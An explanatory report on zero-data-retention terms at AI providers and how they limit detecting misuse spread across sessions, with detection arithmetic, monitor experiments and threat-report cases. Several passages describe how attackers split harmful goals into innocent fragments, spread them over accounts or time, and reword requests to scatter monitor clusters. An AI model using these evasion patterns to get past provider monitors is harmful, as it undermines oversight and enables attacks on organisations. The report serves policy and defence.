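# Zero data retention and the detection of AI misuse across sessions

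## What AI providers record, and what zero data retention removes

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a commitment by an AI provider not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. ZDR is for businesses. Most of them use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. The provider has to approve each customer who wants ZDR.

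Demand for zero data retention comes from organisations with sensitive data. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) lists financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material OpenAI's customers handle. Many of these customers have legal duties, or have made promises to their own clients, that are hard to meet if the provider keeps a copy of everything they send.

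Zero data retention (ZDR) makes misuse harder to detect. Providers forbid some uses of their models and enforce the rules partly by looking at what customers send. A provider that stores nothing can still check each request as it arrives, but it cannot easily go back over fifty requests and notice that together they amount to planning a break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing ZDR-compatible checks judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may show only across several. Anthropic had by then decided to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. By August 2026 the two companies openly disagreed about whether such models could be offered to customers under ZDR.

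### The life of a request

Suppose an insurance company gives its staff an assistant built on a commercial model. When an employee types a question, the company's software adds instructions and any earlier conversation the model needs. It sends all of this (the prompt) to the provider, along with a key that identifies the company's account. It may also attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the individual employee. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them. It advises customers to create them by hashing a username or email address, a one-way scrambling that lets OpenAI tell users apart without receiving their names.

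The provider uses classifiers to check both the prompt and the main model's response. A classifier is a model that scores text or images for signs of a given kind of harm. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models and others through its Azure cloud service, runs these checks in real time and filters content according to set thresholds. It describes the models as stateless, meaning that they don't store prompts or responses. Any data kept from an exchange is therefore in records outside the model. There are five kinds of these records.

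The most revealing record is the text itself. By default, OpenAI saves prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its rules. The retention window, meaning the time a provider holds records before deleting them, is up to 30 days for these logs, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. A few features, such as speech transcription, leave no such log.

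Classifier results are much smaller than the text. One might record only that a certain prompt scored high for hacking and low for everything else. OpenAI treats them as metadata derived from the content and keeps them in the same logs. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its rules, and keeps the scores for up to seven years.

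Providers also record what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, billing information and usage statistics. The provider can learn from this data that the insurer sent four thousand requests on a Tuesday, and perhaps that this was ten times its usual number, but not what anyone asked.

Some features also store content for the customer's benefit. OpenAI calls this stored content application state. A stored conversation lets the insurer's software continue yesterday's exchange without sending it all again, and an uploaded file can be used again for the next question. OpenAI keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them. These features cannot work without storage, so a ZDR agreement does not cover them. A customer with ZDR can still use many of them, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes this as choosing to step outside the arrangement for that data. Anthropic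 is stricter with the business version of Claude Code, its programming tool, and switches off features that need stored prompts once ZDR is in force.

The last kind is cached data, which providers keep to speed up responses. When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the provider can reuse the model's intermediate calculations instead of repeating them. OpenAI may hold these calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them. Anthropic holds similar data in memory, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and deletes both promptly once the cache expires. Both companies allow this under ZDR. A cache is of little use for spotting misuse because a fingerprint matches only identical text, not a reworded request.

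ZDR removes the logged text, as well as application state where a feature can work without it. Providers still keep account data, and at least one, Anthropic, also keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI also sells a weaker control, modified abuse monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs but still lets product features store data.

### Four promises that are easy to confuse

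Discussions of privacy in AI products often conflate four commitments: that the provider will not train on the data, will not store it, will not have people review it, and cannot read it.

A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may well still keep it. OpenAI has not used API data to train its models since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps that data in its logs for up to 30 days. ChatGPT's "temporary" chats stay out of the user's history and are not used for training, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Users could easily mistake the setting for a promise of no storage.

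Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and responses. This promise mattered in 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not affect customers using ZDR because, as OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it had never kept their prompts or responses. ChatGPT Enterprise was also unaffected, but because the court excluded it. OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

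Zero data retention has a few exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it has a legal duty to report, and Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years.

A provider can also store everything and promise to limit who can read it. Anthropic does this for what it calls covered models, the ones whose capabilities it considers most open to misuse. It retains their prompts and responses for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. For some approved customers, Microsoft instead stops storing content for abuse monitoring and stops human review, but automated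 systems, including AI models, may still examine prompts and responses as they pass through.

The strongest of the four is that the provider cannot read the data. It depends on encryption, while the other three depend on the provider doing what it said it would. The encryption usually uses a customer-managed key, which the customer controls and can withdraw, so that nobody can read the stored data without the customer's permission. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was developing storage of this kind on its own servers, with no copy of the keys held by its staff. Even there the promise covers only staff and stored copies, since automated systems would still process the content to look for misuse. ZDR alone does not include this promise, and the provider's machines work on readable text while they answer a request.

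On the single matter of storage, the main kinds of access compare as follows.

| Kind of access | Does the provider store prompts and responses? |
|---|---|
| Consumer account | Yes, until the user deletes them |
| Default business access through an API | Yes, usually for up to 30 days |
| ZDR access | No, apart from stated exceptions |

The consumer row applies to both companies. Both remove a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions such as legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* ZDR is not available to these users. Axios notes that OpenAI's version does not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The companies generally also store conversations from businesses that use the chat products rather than the API, for as long as the workspace's settings or its users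 allow.

Anthropic's statements about the middle row are not quite consistent. It commits to deleting API prompts and responses within 30 days, but in more recent developer documentation it states that, except for covered models, it does not retain conversation content by default. The practice may have changed, or the second statement may be a loose version of the first. Customers without a ZDR agreement are safer assuming that a copy may exist for up to 30 days.

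### One request and many

Single-request screening automatically checks one request and its response, and carries nothing over to the next request. In cross-session monitoring, software or human analysts connect requests over time, and sometimes across accounts, to find patterns of misuse.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of the difference, which Axios quoted. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions in ordinary work, so a classifier strict enough to block them would mostly block administrators. Together, and aimed at one company, the questions begin to look like preparation for an attack. They might still come from a tester the company hired, but the combination gives a reason to investigate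 that no single request would.

Providers also use a method that falls between the two, counting how often a customer's requests are flagged. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced checks that sort requests by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly crosses a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Microsoft likewise scores customers on how often and how severely their content triggers its classifiers, and gives extra weight to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to break its rules).

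A provider can still count suspicious requests under ZDR, because it needs only classifier results and something to attach them to, such as an account or a safety identifier, not the text. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* confirms that, for the models with the greatest hacking ability, OpenAI applies thresholds of suspicious activity to ZDR customers as it does to others, and can limit either one end user or the whole organisation. OpenAI must therefore keep some tally after each request, even when it doesn't keep the text. It also blocks individual suspicious requests, a measure it adds specifically for ZDR customers.

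This memory is limited, though, because a counter rises only when a request looks bad by itself. In Houze's example, each question would probably score low and the tally would stay near zero. With the text gone, nobody could go back and judge the questions together. Someone who sends the same blatant request two hundred times is still fairly easy to catch under ZDR, which best hides misuse that a careful person has split into innocent-looking pieces.

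It is harder to say how much detection suffers in practice. Microsoft warns customers that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but gives no figure. The warning probably deserves some weight, since a company selling the option has little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

The size of the problem depends partly on how much use of AI models escapes cross-session monitoring. Some escapes because of ZDR agreements, and some because of data-protection law, encryption, or customers running models on their own hardware, where the developer never sees a request. It also depends on whether exceptions to ZDR can restore the provider's ability to monitor without breaking the promise the customer relied on. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Covered Models*, announced systems that can leave the monitoring records in storage the customer controls. In OpenAI's design, the company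 would receive only a safety signal, such as an alert's category and severity, without the prompt or response.

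## Why detecting a pattern of misuse needs stored records

A provider that only counts flagged requests ignores most of the classifier's output. The classifier scores every request, and one that falls far below the threshold for a flag may still score slightly higher than harmless traffic usually does. Although one such score is almost no evidence of misuse, four hundred from the same account can be substantial evidence. To combine them, the provider must keep something from each request until the last one arrives. It matters a great deal for ZDR whether the provider keeps a score or the full text.

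### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier gives harmless requests an average score of 0, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. A misuser's requests have the same standard deviation but an average score of δ. If δ is 0.2, the two groups overlap almost completely. Given one request from each group, the classifier would score the misuser's higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

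Now let the provider add up k scores from one account. The misuser's total averages kδ. The random spread of the total grows only with √k, since high and low scores partly cancel. Dividing the total by √k therefore gives a figure whose spread is always 1, and whose average is 0 for a harmless account and δ√k for a misuser. If the provider raises an alarm whenever this figure exceeds a threshold z, it catches the misuser with probability

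Φ(δ√k − z),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. To hold that rate to one per 10,000 harmless accounts, z has to be about 3.72. With δ = 0.2 and k = 400, δ√k is 4, and the provider catches the misuser with probability Φ(0.28), or about 61%.

Single-request screening does far worse at the same rate of false alarms. A harmless account that sends 400 requests can be wrongly flagged on any of them, so the provider can allow only one false alarm in every four million requests. This raises the threshold for a single score to about 5.03. The misuser's requests exceed it roughly seven times in ten million, so the chance that any of the 400 does is about 0.03%, compared with 0.01% for a harmless account.

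Detection also depends on the length of the retention window. If the misuser spreads the 400 requests evenly over 80 days, a 30-day window holds only 150 of them at a time. Then δ√k drops to 2.45, and the chance of an alarm at any one check is about 10%. Checking repeatedly as the window moves would raise the overall chance of an alarm somewhat, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

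The formula assumes that the provider can link all 400 requests to one account and that the scores are independent of each other. Both assumptions make the provider's ability to detect misuse look better than it is.

A misuser with several accounts splits the evidence among them, and one who also does ordinary work on the same account makes the misuse harder to pick out. The table shows the effect of each in the worked example, with the false alarm rate fixed at one per 10,000 harmless accounts.

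| Situation (δ = 0.2, 400 misuse requests) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Single-request screening | 0.03% |
| Pooling all 400 | 61% |
| Pooling the 150 in a 30-day window | 10% |
| Pooling all 400, mixed with 400 ordinary requests | 19% |
| Pooling within each of four unlinked accounts | 16% |
| Pooling all 400, when accounts differ in their normal average | 3% |

The last row is probably the most damaging, because harmless customers differ from one another. A company that tests its clients' security will send slightly suspicious requests all year, and its scores will not average out to 0 however many the provider adds up. Suppose the normal averages of accounts vary with a standard deviation of just 0.1, half the size of δ, and that misusers vary in the same way. The old threshold would then flag about 5% of harmless accounts instead of 0.01%. If the provider raised the threshold to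 get back to 0.01%, it would have a 3% chance of catching the misuser, and even an unlimited number of requests would raise that chance only to about 4%. To do better, the provider needs some other way to tell the security tester from the attacker.

### A running score needs no text

This test needs only the sum of the scores and the number of requests for each account. To apply a 30-day window, the provider needs to store these two numbers for each day. It could delete every prompt as soon as the classifier had scored it.

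A provider could also keep a running score for longer than it would be willing to keep any text. A score kept for 80 days would catch the slow misuser in the example with a probability of 61%, compared with 10% for complete records kept for 30 days and then deleted. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data is not enough, and that detection requires data the company can correlate across time and accounts. The arithmetic supports the need for some kind of record, but it doesn't show that the records must contain prompts and responses.

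However, summing the scores helps only if the individual scores carry some signal of misuse. If δ is 0, the provider flags misusers and innocent customers at the same rate, whatever the value of k. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which a running-score monitor raised alarms on 12.1% of successful attacks made up of polite messages and on 15.1% of harmless conversations.

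The example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze has the same difficulty, because a score for a single question can't reflect that all the questions are about one company. A provider could store the company's name with the score, but it would then be keeping some of the customer's content.

### What does need the text

Stored text lets a provider apply a better classifier to old requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better classifier can help. They generated biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer, and used a weaker model to split them into harmless-looking parts. They had a standard safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, tell these parts from parts of questions that models normally answer. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item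 above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier reached 0.60 as released and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the same kind.

In the worked example, that improvement would raise δ from about 0.36 to about 1.0, reducing the number of requests a provider must pool for an even chance of detection from 108 to 14. A provider with stored text could run the improved classifier on everything in its retention window as soon as it was ready. If the provider had kept only the old scores, it would have to start again with new requests.

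Stored text also lets investigators search past sessions after a discovery. The lead often comes from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large group of accounts that North Korean operatives used to get and keep remote technology jobs under false pretences. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more through private exchanges of intelligence. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic credits a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner with starting the review that uncovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. The operator was producing scripts and news items for a local radio station, work that might well have scored low for harm. Account details such as payment data can support part of such a search. But if the lead is a false name or a web address that appeared only in the prompts,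 a provider that hasn't stored the text can't search for it.

Stored records can also help link accounts. In the same 2026 report, Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce false news stories. Each time, his program requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. This repeated format could link accounts even if they shared no name or payment card. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected these 29, but it has since built detection around the operation's patterns of behaviour.

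The remaining use of stored records is checking whether an alarm is right. Applied to a million harmless accounts and ten misusers, the test from the worked example produces about 100 false alarms and six correct ones. All of these accounts have high totals, so the scores can't separate the correct alarms from the false ones, and a person or a program has to look at what the accounts were doing. Anthropic says that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and OpenAI considers the context across interactions important for telling legitimate activity from misuse. If the customer has kept the records, the reviewer doesn't have to work for the provider.

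### Experiments with monitors that read sequences

Several research groups have built monitors that look at many requests together. Their results suggest that a harmful sequence is fairly easy to recognise once its requests have been put together, but that finding those requests in ordinary traffic and assembling them is difficult.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as email. In one part of the benchmark, a user divides a harmful goal into between three and thirteen innocent-looking requests within one conversation. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on these divided tasks. The benchmark measures detection with a generous allowance for false alarms, up to 10% of harmless transcripts.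 Every monitor did badly on divided tasks when credit was given only for a first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. An alarm after the agent has sent off stolen passwords is useful for an investigation but doesn't stop the theft.

A pattern of misuse is harder to detect when the harmful requests are mixed in with a user's other work. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts each. Their monitor selected the 30 prompts with the highest individual scores and gave them to a language model to assess together. With Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so much of the benefit depends on the model's ability to reason about the prompts. A simpler monitor that used only the most recent prompts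 failed once the ratio of harmless to harmful requests was high enough. The better monitor also produced far more false alarms when that ratio was high.

This design has some appeal as a compromise because it stores at most 30 prompts per user instead of everything. Those 30 would still be customer content, and probably the most sensitive part. The monitor also relies on linking each request to a single user.

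A year later, Brown and a largely different team dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). They set up an attack in which one model divided a hacking exercise into what looked like routine engineering jobs and gave each job to a separate agent with no information about the rest. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught essentially all attacks that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of the divided ones.

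Their own monitor works across accounts, in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from any account.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious members, and the system adds up their highest scores.
4. If the sum passes a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough alone, a language model reads the collected evidence and decides whether to refuse the request.

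The third step applies a version of the pooling test to a cluster of similar requests instead of an account. The fourth step requires the text.

The team hid these attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The single-conversation monitor caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

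That is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the failure on divided attacks might suggest. The 1.5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a large provider to act on automatically, because at a million conversations a day it would mean 15,000 wrongful interruptions. Misuse in real traffic is presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the team found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

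The same researchers had six people who fully understood how the monitor worked attack it for two months. Changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several clusters and delay its detection, so the team altered the design. They also found, without looking for it, that the monitor was good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants, often from different accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping fairly early. This is some of the best evidence that records from other sessions add something that a long single conversation does not.

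Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, went further and assumed that the provider knows nothing about who sent each request. For each request, their system stores two embeddings and its decision, but no text. One embedding captures the literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful plan close together, even if they are about different subjects. When a new request closely matches an earlier one in literal meaning, the system repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close enough to one already stored.

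The system blocked at least one fragment of 77% of harmful plans in test data drawn from a collection of 3.6 million requests, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On average, it first intervened between the second and third fragment. The test plans were new to the system, but the same three models had split both the training and the test plans into fragments, so attacks written by other means may be harder to catch.

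The false-alarm figure from Sun and colleagues is also per request, not per account. If errors were independent and occurred at the full 0.2% rate, more than half of harmless accounts that sent 400 requests would have at least one blocked. The limit in the worked example was one account in 10,000.

*TwinGate* is the experiment that comes closest to what a provider might do without storing prompts, but it stores embeddings of requests rather than only a running score. An embedding helps detect misuse because it preserves much of what the request was about, so a customer who was promised ZDR might reasonably object to its being stored.

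### Three campaigns and how Anthropic found them

Providers' own investigations should be better evidence than simulations because they involve real attackers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites two of the company's cases from 2025 as examples of misuse that can "only surface when our safeguards classifiers can zoom out across many requests". The company's published accounts of those cases support this claim less clearly than one might expect.

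The earlier case is a data-extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes, some demanding more than $500,000. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it detected the campaign. It banned the accounts, then began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, along with another detection method.

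This case may not have required a view across sessions. The criminal kept a file of standing instructions that accompanied every interaction. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, but also detailed methods of attack, which a good enough classifier might have caught in a single request. Anthropic built a new classifier afterwards, which fits this reading, although the company may equally have needed the wider view to notice the campaign.

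The espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November, fits the argument better. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

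Even in this case, it is uncertain whether Anthropic needed stored text to detect the misuse. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A provider could notice that from usage statistics, which it keeps under ZDR anyway, or from a running score. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, which goes a little further than Anthropic's own account. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could have worked out which organisations to warn during its ten days of investigation without reading what the group had asked Claude to do.

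In September 2026 Anthropic reported an operation against roughly fifty organisations, run by Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom were university students. They took student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's production systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved target lists and stolen credentials from one session to the next.

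In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) uses this operation to illustrate why screening single requests is not enough. The case suggests this but does not prove it, because Anthropic does not explain how it found the group. The saved files could even have made detection within one session easier, since each new session could begin with the accumulated history of the campaign. We cannot judge from the published description how visible that history was in any one request.

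So the reports show that attackers divide their work and carry it on over many sessions, but not that stored prompts and responses were decisive in detecting any of the three campaigns. There is stronger evidence that stored records helped after detection, particularly in the espionage case, and in the investigations that began with outside information. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of the accounts it banned had ZDR, and a campaign that ran undetected through a ZDR account would not appear in a threat report.

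## What zero-retention agreements delete and what they leave

A provider can maintain a running score for a ZDR customer only if it keeps classifier results after deleting the text. Anthropic confirms that it keeps them. OpenAI and Microsoft still act on repeated suspicious requests from customers whose text they don't log, so each must keep some record of earlier requests. Google and Amazon publish nothing about whether they keep classifier results.

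The companies also differ in what they store by default. OpenAI logs nearly every exchange unless it has approved the customer for an exemption, while Amazon stores nothing for most of the models it sells.

### OpenAI's settings

By default, OpenAI may hold two copies of an exchange. It keeps one in its abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. It may store the other as application state, depending on how the customer's software sends the request. If the software uses the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for text requests, OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days unless the software sets the "store" parameter to false.

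A customer can remove these copies in stages:

1. The software sets "store" to false. OpenAI then keeps no application state for that response, but the exchange still goes into the abuse-monitoring log. The customer needs no approval for this.
2. OpenAI approves the customer for modified abuse monitoring and leaves prompts and responses out of the log. It still stores responses as application state unless the software sets "store" to false.
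3. OpenAI approves the customer for ZDR. It leaves prompts and responses out of the log and also treats "store" as false on every request to the Responses and Chat Completions interfaces, even if the software asks for true.

Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI may therefore hold the full text of a conversation for the customer's use while its abuse-monitoring log contains none of it. OpenAI doesn't say whether its investigators could read that copy.

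Developers could easily mistake "store = false" for zero retention. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers the same setting for models it hosts. AWS's *Data retention* warns that for some models AWS may still keep the data for safety review, even though the customer can no longer retrieve it.

ZDR also doesn't cover every endpoint, or separate function, of the API. Uploaded files, searchable document collections, batches of requests, fine-tuning jobs and agents that run on OpenAI's servers leave application state, which OpenAI generally keeps until the customer deletes it. The endpoints it does cover have smaller exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps spoken responses for an hour so that a conversation can continue.

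OpenAI doesn't publish its criteria for approving customers and refers interested customers to its sales team. Once OpenAI approves an organisation, its administrators can apply ZDR to everything or choose a setting for each project. One of those settings is no exemption, so a company with ZDR may have some projects that OpenAI logs in full.

Some customers may end up without ordinary abuse-monitoring logs because of where they want their data stored. OpenAI requires customers who store data in Australia, Canada, Japan or most other regions outside the United States to have either modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, and both mean giving up the ordinary log. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts two arrangements that let it retain some content for safety purposes.

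### Anthropic's agreement

Anthropic approves ZDR through its sales team, one organisation at a time, so a company with several Anthropic organisations needs approval for each. Anthropic does not offer ZDR for its consumer plans, its business chat products, or the web console where developers test prompts. Qualified Enterprise customers can get a separate ZDR arrangement for Claude Code, but only on Anthropic's own platform. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires 30 days of storage unless it expressly authorises an exception.

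Within the API, Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code-execution service for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, and transcripts of agents that run on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them.

Agent records may matter most, because an agent can carry on a long project over many sessions, but the rule on hosted agents does not preserve all of them. A customer can run the agent software on its own machines and use Anthropic only for the model's responses, which ZDR covers. Anthropic's memory tool is also eligible for ZDR, because the customer stores the memory files. An agent built this way can resume last week's work from its notes, while Anthropic has no text from last week to compare with today's requests.

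### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google Cloud, which sells the Gemini models to businesses through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, logs much less text for abuse monitoring than OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, classifiers check the traffic, and Google may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from the standard online terms, are exempt by default.

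Logging only after a classifier flags something leaves much the same gap as ZDR. If no classifier flags any of the questions in Houze's example, Google has no reason to log them, and nobody can later read them together. The longer retention window doesn't help because it applies only to logged prompts.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists steps that a customer with a Master Agreement still has to take to get zero retention. The customer has to turn off a cache that may hold data derived from prompts on disk for up to 24 hours, and set "store" to false in an interface that otherwise saves conversations. Some features are incompatible with zero retention. Google keeps prompts and output for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps, and keeps session data from its Deep Research agent for seven days.

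Google also uses the term ZDR more loosely than OpenAI and Anthropic. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, Google Cloud may log every prompt and response for up to 30 days in the customer's own cloud environment. Its software can turn the text into anonymised "shingles" (usually short overlapping fragments used to compare documents) and analyse patterns of use. Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for Master Agreement customers because they stay in the customer's environment and Google's staff don't review them.

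Microsoft stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days, according to an answer on its support site, so that its staff can review suspected abuse. It separates this data by region and by customer resource, which presumably makes it harder for reviewers to compare activity across customers. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply to turn the storage off, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

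Microsoft also calls this option modified abuse monitoring. Approval ends human review as well, but the automated checks continue. If these checks detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access, or ask the customer to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of later restrictions.

Amazon sells models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock generally doesn't store prompts or responses, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, but some models are now exceptions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it, and analyses it with automated tools. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for full ZDR. AWS also stores all traffic to certain recent Claude models, under special terms.

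Bedrock customers can choose a setting called "none", which forbids all storage. Bedrock then refuses any request to a model that requires storage. An administrator can impose this setting on a whole company, so a single team can't weaken it to use a newer model.

The table compares the companies' ordinary terms in late 2026, excluding legally required storage and special terms for the most capable models.

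| Service | Text stored by default | Who can get zero retention | What zero retention does not cover | Classifier results under zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Nearly all, up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves | Stored conversations, files, batches, hosted agents | Some record kept; period not published |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Organisations Anthropic approves | Business chat products, console, files, batches, hosted agents | Kept; period not published |
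| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Master Agreement customers who also change settings | Google Maps and Search lookups, Deep Research | Not published |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Text for possible human review, up to 30 days | Managed customers Microsoft approves | Features that store data | Some record implied; details not published |
| Amazon Bedrock | None for most models; flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, up to 30 days | Everyone for most models; eligible customers for OpenAI models | Models that require storage | Not published |

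### Which classifier results survive

Anthropic gives the clearest answer, but it doesn't say how long it keeps the results. Under its ordinary business terms, it keeps scores from chats that its classifiers flag as violations for up to seven years. It doesn't say whether this limit also applies to ZDR customers, or how long it keeps results for requests that no classifier flagged.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It describes ZDR as excluding "customer content" from its abuse-monitoring logs, which also hold classifier outputs. Read literally, this allows OpenAI to keep the classifier outputs in those logs for up to 30 days, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. The best evidence that it keeps some information between requests is still the threshold of suspicious activity it applies to ZDR customers of its cybersecurity models, since applying that threshold requires some memory of earlier requests.

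Recurring abuse can still lead to restrictions after Microsoft has stopped storing a customer's text, which implies that Microsoft also keeps some record of earlier detections. It doesn't describe that record or say how long it keeps it.

Amazon and Google disclose less about what they keep. In Bedrock's "none" setting, AWS writes no request or response data to durable storage, but it doesn't say whether a classifier score counts as such data. Google exempts Master Agreement customers from prompt logging but doesn't mention scores. Either company could be keeping a score for each account, and its customers couldn't tell from the published terms.

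It also matters whether the "result" a provider keeps is a score or only a flag. The running score described earlier requires a number for every request, including the many that fall below the threshold for a flag. Suppose a provider instead records only whether each request was flagged, with a threshold that one harmless request in 1,000 crosses. The misuser in the worked example, whose 400 requests each score slightly above normal, would collect about 0.8 flags on average, compared with 0.4 for a harmless account with as many requests.

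To limit false alarms to one per 10,000 harmless accounts, the provider would have to wait for five flags. It would then catch the misuser about 0.1% of the time, compared with 61% if it kept every score. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which kind of record it keeps for ZDR customers, so outsiders can't judge whether those records are enough to catch a careful misuser or only a blatant one.

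### Records split between clouds and developers

The same model can have quite different storage terms depending on who sells it. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, but a customer that buys it directly from Anthropic still needs approval for ZDR. AWS stores nothing from the model on Bedrock, whatever setting the customer chooses. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other developers' models, except those it designates as "Advanced AI". Opus 4.8 gets that designation only when a customer uses it within Anthropic's programme for approved cybersecurity work.

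Anthropic's approval process decides who gets zero data retention only on the platforms that Anthropic runs. Other customers can get the same treatment for many Claude models by buying from a cloud company on ordinary terms.

The terms for OpenAI's models also depend on the seller. Google designates the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models as Advanced AI and logs all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, about as much as OpenAI logs by default. AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag. Customers may be able to get an exemption on either cloud, but an exemption on Google's needs the developer's approval.

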